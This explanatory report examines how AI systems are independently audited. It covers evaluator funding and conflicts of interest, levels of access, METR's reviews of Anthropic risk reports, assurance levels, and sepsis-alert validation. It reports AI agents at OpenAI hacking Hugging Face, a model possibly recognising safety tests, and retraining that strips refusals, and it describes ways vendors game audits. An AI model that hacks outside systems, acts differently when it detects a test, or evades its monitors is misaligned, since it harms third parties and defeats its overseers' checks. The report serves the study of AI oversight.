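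Public money also ties the institute to politics. A minister seeking investment from AI companies may not welcome a damning report on one of them, and a new government can change the institute's priorities or budget. Kalkar and colleagues want to protect the body that oversees AI evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps, which might mean putting it outside government. Public money doesn't guarantee access either, because an institute without legal powers needs the developer's consent, as METR does.

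Governments can also leave the testing to a private company. In early 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made such an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplied developers with training data. According to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, the government would help create the tests, Scale would run them for developers of any size, and the developers would choose whether to share their results with the institute. This spares the government the cost of building its own laboratory, but it lets developers withhold bad results. In June 2025 Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale. Most rules on conflicts of interest cover what individual auditors own and would not address a developer's stake in the auditing company.

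### Pools, dues and insurers

Under a pooled fund, every developer pays a fee and someone else chooses the auditor. The best evidence for this arrangement is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more truthfully once plants stopped choosing and paying them. Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the initial money. That would be quick to set up, but the companies could leave, and their association would help run the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. A separate administrator would collect the fees, then choose and pay a qualified evaluator for each job.

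They draw on several existing schemes, which differ in how much power the paying company keeps:

- Public companies in the United States must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that inspects financial auditors. This makes the inspector's income secure, but the companies still hire their own auditors.
- The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm and can appoint the reviewer itself. The firm pays the bill in either case.
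- Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, for six years. Meta can't take the money back, and it can't end a member's contract without the consent of the trustees. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

The British arrangement is the most useful model for AI because it shows that a company can pay for a review without controlling it. The most important factors are who picks the reviewer and who can dismiss them. A regulator could use this approach with very few developers and without first building a large fund.

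Membership dues are a weaker version of a pool. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on factory safety, pay fees on a sliding scale for a shared secretariat, but only brands that choose to sign contribute. The Coalition for Health AI also collects dues from its members. A body funded this way can risk offending one small member, but it would struggle if it lost its five largest.

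Insurers have a better reason than most to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural clients for auditors. This argument is persuasive for ordinary losses, such as a faulty coding agent that deletes a customer's files. It is less persuasive for biological risk, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. One that owes at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether an attack would cost a billion dollars or a trillion. Insurers can also decline to cover AI, and some have already asked regulators to let them exclude it.

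### The cost to small developers

A flat fee is hardest on small companies. Suppose an audit costs $500,000, and three developers need one. The largest has annual revenue of $20 billion, and the other two have $5 million each. If each pays for its own audit, the large developer spends 0.0025 per cent of its revenue and each small one spends 10 per cent. If all three instead contribute to a pool in proportion to revenue, each small developer pays about $375 and the large one pays the rest of the $1.5 million.

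A pool can't spread the staff time an audit takes across companies, though. A company with twelve employees may need to assign two of them to work with the auditors for a month. Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might abandon a product because they can't manage even a basic audit. They propose limiting frontier audits to developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. This would exempt most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous specialised biology model. They accept that some such models may need audits too.

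### Who can do the work

Few people can do this work, so money is only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 21 to 50 staff at the time of their survey, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. There would not be enough people if every frontier developer asked for the most demanding kind of audit at once.

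Evaluators compete with the companies they evaluate to hire researchers. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs researchers who might otherwise work at a frontier developer, and they are expensive to hire because pay at those companies has risen rapidly. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Some recruits come from the companies, including an economist who joined METR from OpenAI in 2025, but in spring 2026 METR also hired people from leading doctoral programmes and some of its own contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

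Former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, but they may also share its assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. The researchers worry about an intellectual monoculture, which payment rules do not address. A team of former AI researchers may all think of the same way to misuse a model and overlook how a tired nurse would use it. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for the field, are all in the United States or Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a study that found people from the global South consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

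Brundage and colleagues would enlarge the pool of auditors by training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. They also suggest that large accounting or consulting firms work with small specialist groups, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should have to prove their skill. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test samples into an analyst's normal work without identifying them, and AI evaluators could be tested the same way, using a model with a known hidden fault.

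Fear of lawsuits may keep some qualified people out of auditing. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit could sue an auditor with a tiny fraction of its wealth, so a small firm might reasonably decline to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of blame when something goes wrong.

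### AEF-1 and the rules on conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for outside evaluations. Evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators choose their own methods. They should report who did the work, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication.

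SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard says that it lets no developer exercise financial or organisational control over its research. A developer sees the public report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but it can't have a result removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

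AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure and binds only those who adopt it. It was also written by evaluators, including SecureBio, METR and AVERI. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped draft it, calls it an early "bronze standard". The AVERI paper recommends additional measures, including cooling-off periods, public registers of auditors' financial interests, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. It also proposes a body like the PCAOB that could inspect AI auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

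The proposals differ most on share ownership. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule, from guidance by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, that anyone who directly owns shares in the company under audit, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the evaluation. Financial auditors are subject to similar rules. Under the PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an auditor's holdings are combined with their family's to determine whether the stake is large enough to matter.

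The stricter rule is hard on former employees of private AI companies, who often can't sell their shares quickly. It also doesn't cover assessors who hold shares in a rival of the company being audited. Someone who left OpenAI with a large shareholding would have to stand aside from an audit of OpenAI but could still assess Google, and might profit from a bad report. A public register would at least let readers see this conflict.

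Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. METR sells neither, but it has helped developers write their safety policies and also reviews their risk assessments. Even an unpaid adviser can become attached to a policy it helped write. A ban that covered free advice would make METR more independent, but developers would lose the help of one of the few outside groups that know how to write such policies.

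### Safeguards for a very small market

Several standard safeguards, most clearly limits on income from one client, assume a market with many auditors and many clients. An auditor that works only for frontier developers and earns the same amount from each needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share of its income below 15 per cent, and more than ten to keep it below 10 per cent. Only four companies took part in METR's pilot. An auditor could add other work, such as testing hospital software, but a biosecurity specialist has few such options.

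Replacing the whole audit organisation every few years makes little sense when only two or three others can do the job. Changing the person who leads the audit is more practical. A short cooling-off period is also more practical than a long one, because someone who waits two years before auditing a former employer will know much less about how it trains its models.

Some rules are easy to adopt even in a small field. Evaluators can refuse pay that depends on results, disclose all funding and free model use, and keep people who own shares in the audited company off the audit. The lead auditor can also sign the report by name, which Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing. These rules should be the minimum, but they don't relieve the pressure METR describes, which comes from evaluators needing access to the company's next model.

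The most valuable safeguard is a right for the evaluator to keep its access whatever it finds. A contract could guarantee access to every major model for three years, allow the evaluator to publish without the developer's approval, and require a public notice if either side withdraws. The next most valuable safeguard is to have a regulator or an independent fund choose the evaluator. Even with only three candidates, an evaluator would then have less to gain from pleasing the developer. A second team should also repeat some of the tests, because evaluators who all know one another may be slow to question each other's work.

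Only governments can impose most of this on an unwilling company. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but in November Kalkar and colleagues still described a market in which frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. An evaluator could refuse any contract that lets a company withdraw without public notice, but with no law requiring the evaluation, the company could refuse to take part.

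## What auditors may see and how sure they can be

A company that agrees to an audit usually still decides how much the auditor sees. The sepsis vendor could offer only a login to the finished product, or it could also share its code, training data and complaint records. An auditor with only the login may be unable to conclude much, even with excellent work.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms for access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, which covers everything around the model.

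| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Faults that the auditor's own questions trigger | Whether other questions would trigger worse ones, and whether a refusal came from the model or a filter |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Weak points that those internals help to find | Whatever the remaining internals would show |
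| White-box | The weights, the internal signals (activations) and the ability to retrain the model | Abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed | How the developer built the model, and what other models it has |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results, help from staff | Where a fault came from and what the company already knew | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

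With black-box access, an auditor of the biological claim could put thousands of virology questions to the model. One dangerous answer would prove a fault, but even a thousand safe answers would prove much less, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible questions. METR (2026) met a related limit when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, mainly through the interface that outside software uses to query the model. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. More access might not have solved this, since METR said it needed more hard tasks.

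White-box access lets auditors search for faults more efficiently. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to a question would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models often retain the underlying knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed the refusals. Retraining is a very useful test of the biological claim because it approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights.

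Reading a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in conversations, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If the activations don't differ, the model is unlikely to be adapting to users' politics. But these methods are imperfect, and Casper and colleagues call thorough analysis of large models an open challenge.

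Outside-the-box access is often the most useful kind for an ordinary buyer. Training records might show that the sepsis model learned from the patients of a single hospital, so the auditor would know which patients to test first. Internal results might show that the vendor already knew about a weakness. Auditors still have to run the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditee gives the auditor the same system, and the same answers, as everyone else.

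### Passing the test without fixing the product

Regulators can search for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of how Meta responded to such searches in Japan. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made the library look cleaner without the expense of checking advertisers systematically. In Carrier Management's version of the story (2025), a former Meta fraud investigator called this "regulatory theater". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta rejected that description, saying the deletions were part of genuine enforcement, and that Japan did not impose the advertiser checks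 it had been considering.

A vendor can cheat in this way by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor tests whether the sepsis alert flags two groups of patients at similar rates. Let d be the true gap between the two rates, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and n the number of test patients in the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues prove that a vendor who knows the test set must change at least (d − ε) × n answers to pass. With 400 patients split equally and a gap 0.01 above the limit, the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or two answers.

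One defence is to plant records for which the auditor already knows the product's real output, perhaps from querying it as an ordinary customer. If the vendor changes m of the N answers it supplies, the chance of catching it with k planted records is 1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k, where q is the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a planted record. If the vendor changes two of 400 answers, and the auditor plants five records with q at 0.8, the auditor would catch the vendor only 2 per cent of the time.

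Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding from the vendor which records the auditor checks. The vendor computes answers for a much larger set of records, say 2,000, and commits to them. The auditor then reads 400 of those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which ones were read. To lower the gap by 0.01 across the whole set, the vendor must now change ten answers instead of two.

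Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so on its own this doesn't make detection more likely. The benefit comes from the vendor not knowing which 400 records the auditor will draw. Those records may show a bigger gap than the full set does, so a vendor who wants to be confident of passing has to overcorrect. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the overcorrection needed. In this example, it gives about 220 changed answers for a 95 per cent chance of passing, which raises the chance of detection to 37 per cent.

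That number overstates the protection somewhat. The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, but a smaller number might also work, and a vendor willing to accept roughly even odds could still change about ten answers. In this example, the formula also assumes that the auditor tolerates a gap of more than 0.21, far more than a typical fairness rule allows, although larger samples reduce this figure. In calculations using three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little with a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the records. The protocol is worthwhile because it makes cheating riskier, though it doesn't prevent cheating.

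A vendor can also behave well during the audit and change the product afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyse a company that swaps its model but keeps every answer it gave the auditor, so that repeating the questions reveals nothing. They prove that if the company's type of model can fit any pattern of data, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because an answer about one patient places no constraint on the answer about any other. If the auditor has checked 400 patients out of 10,000, the company must keep the alert's behaviour for those 400 but can change it for the other 9,600. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and gaps between groups, not biological risk, but language models are extremely flexible, so it gives little reason to expect that a list of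 good answers will constrain them. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

An auditor who knows the subject well has another defence. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor works out in advance which models would be plausible for the task, then treats a set of answers that no plausible model would give as suspicious. This works only while the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) offers further proofs about platforms that manipulate safety audits, but its results come from synthetic data, and nobody has yet tried them on a real audit. Auditors can already take simpler precautions, such as keeping their questions private, asking some of them through ordinary customer accounts, and checking that the model they tested is the one on sale.

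### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. The model could be misused, and anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product without paying to train it. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a test loses much of its value once the company has seen it. Hospitals must protect their patients' records.

The simplest protection is to keep sensitive material on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues describe a form of remote access that lets auditors run almost any analysis there without copying the weights. In another version, auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. Neither is perfectly safe, because a clever auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, though revealing a small sample of the weights themselves is unlikely to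 do much harm. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer should be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection, which seems better than letting the developer refuse on its own authority.

Auditors can also go to the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and companies considering a merger use "clean rooms", closed environments where a few people may read confidential papers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as using monitored laptops and dividing sensitive material among auditors so that no one sees all of it. But auditors may then miss a fault that shows up only when someone compares two sets of records.

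On-site access can still be narrow. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report for what happened before and after.

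Confidentiality agreements cover what auditors remember after they leave. Financial auditors work under contracts with penalties for leaks, and Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level a company already accepts from its employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk, since AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers.

Secure computing goes further by letting two parties run a test without revealing their inputs to each other. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the data it is processing, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The sepsis vendor could load its model into one and the hospital its patient records, and only the agreed result, such as the share of cases flagged, would come out. BeeKeeper AI sells a service of this kind for health data. The technique is less mature for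 frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that by January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and an enclave alone doesn't show that the vendor loaded the same model it sells.

### Auditing an organisation

Tests of a model can't show whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a frontier developer's policy forbids release until its head of biosecurity has approved the test results. An auditor would first read the policy, the release checklist and the minutes of meetings where managers discussed the model. The auditor would then interview managers and, ideally, the junior staff who run the tests, because they know what happens when a deadline is close.

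Interviews are useful but easy to overrate. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, notes that METR interviewed an employee to verify many of the company's claims. It suggests that this could reassure people who fear that developers lie about safety testing. One employee's account can expose a careless error or a contradiction, but it offers little protection against a lie the company has agreed on. Anthropic did credit METR's questions with speeding up some changes to its practices.

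The auditor then compares what people say with a sample of the records, and the source of that sample matters. Ten cases picked from the biosecurity team's file of approvals will all have an approval, but an auditor who picks ten releases from the server logs and looks for the matching approvals may find a release that nobody approved.

Accountants distinguish between a control that exists on the day they check and one that worked throughout a period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but that the filters did not run on some contractor traffic until April 2026. An auditor who checked only whether the filters existed in June 2025 would have correctly reported that they did and missed the gap, which Anthropic itself disclosed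 in its August 2026 risk report.

Random sampling might not have caught the gap either. If the filter is off in 5 per cent of all conversations and an auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of finding no failures is about 5 per cent, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower. If the filter is off in only one conversation in a thousand, the chance of missing it is 94 per cent. An auditor would do better to list every route by which someone can reach the model, including contractors, staff and business customers, and sample each one separately. Monitoring systems need the same scrutiny as filters, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in the one that OpenAI used to watch its AI agents.

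### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed public records of how an outside check of a frontier developer works. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

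According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. However, it saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey participants, which turned out to be important.

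The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. METR objected that this answer did not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

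In March, METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that all five had changed their answers. It learned only through further correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called the count a significant issue in its original review, published in May, and removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. No member of the public could have found this error, and METR itself missed it at first.

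METR also objected that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, when AI that did all the engineering and experiments under human direction could still speed up progress dangerously. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and the absence of any credible sign, after months of public use, that the model was automating a risky field of science. That evidence was a sensible basis for a conclusion in May, but an auditor deciding before release whether a model was safe would not have months of public use to consider.

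Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR says it wants to stop giving companies a general veto and leave them only the right to redact.

The sabotage review shows how an auditor can check redactions on the public's behalf. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages that it had removed from the public version. METR considered what kind of information each passage contained, whether Anthropic's stated reason was sound, whether the redaction was fair given the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Its main objections concerned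 evidence in the public version. It argued that the model may have recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring, and that a small staff survey was a poor way to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

Later reviews varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers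 move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

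The auditor saw more in November than in the spring, but less of the basis for its conclusions was made public. This tradeoff may be unavoidable, because companies will probably share their most sensitive data only if they can keep it unpublished. A clear statement about redactions helps a good deal. In its earlier report on four companies, METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers could not tell how much else was missing.

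### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and the wording of the conclusion shows which one was given. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and gives an opinion on whether the claim is right. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, which often consists mostly of enquiries and comparisons of figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong.

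In a reasonable-assurance report on the sepsis alert, the auditor might give the opinion that it flagged at least 80 per cent of cases at this hospital between January and June. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor would say that they had found no reason to believe the vendor's figure was misstated. The auditor may never have opened a patient record for the limited-assurance report, but a hurried hospital manager could easily take the two reports to mean the same thing. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because auditors work from samples and people can forge documents.

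### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have adapted this idea for frontier developers. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and each level relies less on the company's honesty than the one below it. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
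| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and wider company practices | Some model internals, full safety arguments, decision records, staff interviews | Months | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are typical | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | Full access to every model, training data and internal messages about safety | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
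| AAL-4, very high | All activities, including the computing hardware | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Continuous | The company will cheat if it can | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

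The invented developer's claim that its new model adds no serious biological risk illustrates how much more assurance each higher level would provide. At AAL-1, an evaluator might spend three weeks questioning the model with its filters on and off. If the unfiltered model gave expert help with a pathogen, and the filters were easy to get around, there would be serious reason to doubt the claim. If the tests revealed nothing alarming, the evaluator could report only that they had found no evidence of danger. The evaluator would be relying on the company's word that the filters covered all its customers and that it had no riskier version in use internally.

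An AAL-2 auditor would check some of those statements. It would rerun a sample of the company's biosecurity tests to see whether the company had reported only the favorable results, interview staff about the decision to release the model, and confirm that the tested model matched the one on sale. It might also find that the filters were off for some contractors, but only if it happened to sample that traffic.

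At AAL-3, continuous monitoring of every deployment should reveal such a gap in much less than eleven months. AAL-4 is for a reader who suspects that the developer is training a secret model on hidden computers. Auditors would inspect the hardware, test samples of it for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Few customers or insurers would need that much proof, but Brundage and colleagues think governments might, for example to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

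The scale separates degrees of trust in the company well, but it does much less to grade the quality of the tests. Even the developer may not know whether a model's answers would help a novice succeed in a real laboratory, because that is a hard scientific question. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that the company carried out an experiment honestly, even if the experiment was poor. Brundage and colleagues describe an AAL-3 conclusion as highly likely to be true. That is plausible for a claim about which models a company has trained, but for a claim about biological risk it also depends on how well anyone can measure that risk.

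Real reviews also don't fit neatly into the levels, because each level combines scope, access and time. METR's reviewers worked inside OpenAI, but only for six days, and they examined one week of events. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on extensive internal data but covered only one kind of risk. Auditors should therefore report their access, duration and assumptions separately, and use the level as shorthand.

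AAL-2 looks like a sensible minimum for the invented developer, because the developer's claim depends heavily on the filters. An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says about where those filters run.

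## Testing whether a system performs as claimed

An auditor with full access to the sepsis alert still has to measure how well it works. The vendor claims that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis. Whether the audit confirms that figure depends on which patients the auditor counts, how they decide who had sepsis, and how early the alert has to fire.

The invented alert closely resembles a real one, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Researchers have tested it often enough to show how each step of an audit can go wrong.

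### Fixing the claim

The auditor first needs to know which patients the vendor's claim covers, what score triggers a page, who receives it and what that person should do next. A nurse who only has to take a second look at the patient can tolerate many more false alarms than a doctor who has to decide about antibiotics.

The result of a test also depends on what the auditor counts as one success. Software that recalculates every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores for one patient. An auditor can check whether the patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or whether sepsis followed within a few hours of each high score. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did both for the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it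 flagged later developed sepsis. But staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one case that began within the next four hours.

A complete claim might read: "Among adults admitted through the emergency department, a score of 20 or more flags at least 80 per cent of those who develop sepsis, before any clinician has begun treating them for it, with at most seven false alerts for each true one." Setting the threshold in advance matters because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the product look best.

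### Patients the developer has not seen

A model can do well on the patients it learned from by picking up quirks in their records that don't help it predict anything elsewhere. Developers therefore hold back some patients and test the model on them, which statisticians call internal validation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as testing on people from a different place, period or setting. External validation is the stronger check because the held-back patients share most of the quirks of the patients the model learned from.

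The second version of Epic's model complicates this because hospitals retrain it on their own records, so the test patients have to come from a later period. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

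### Deciding who had sepsis

No single laboratory test shows whether a patient had sepsis, so the auditor has to choose a definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits. They found 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3, the definition most common in clinical research, 3,881 with one that public health officials use for surveillance, and 2,366 with the one used for US hospital quality reports. A vendor who can pick the definition after the test has a good deal of control over the result.

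When researchers compute Sepsis-3 from electronic records, they also miss some cases, because they count only patients for whom clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. They therefore classify a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having it, and they don't count the alert's failure to flag that patient as an error. Doctors who read the full charts would catch some of these cases, but reading thousands of charts is slow, so a sensible auditor would have them read a random sample.

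Timing can matter even more than the definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the model flagged 79 per cent of sepsis cases, almost exactly the invented vendor's figure. That fell to 38 per cent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 20 per cent when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun testing or treating for sepsis.

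Researchers call this problem label leakage. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient formally met the definition. Early scores are also based on less data, which may explain some of the fall. Still, an alert that mostly fires after the doctor has acted can be almost useless on a ward even if it performs excellently in a test.

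### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends heavily on which patients the test includes. At Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and they were presumably easy to rank as low risk. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that plans to run the alert only on admitted patients.

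A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that among patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent turn out to have the condition. The AUROC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although hardly any patient's predicted risk would then be high enough to prompt treatment. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23 per cent more women had cancer than it had predicted, so a surgeon who relied on its percentages would have underestimated the risk of cancer.

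Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. At their hospitals, no more than half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

### Error rates: a worked example

Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients. At one hospital 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, and at the other 2 per cent do.

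| Measure | What it means | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis patients whom the alert flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Specificity | Share of other patients whom it leaves alone | 810 of 900 (90%) | 882 of 980 (90%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who don't | 810 of 830 (98%) | 882 of 886 (99.5%) |
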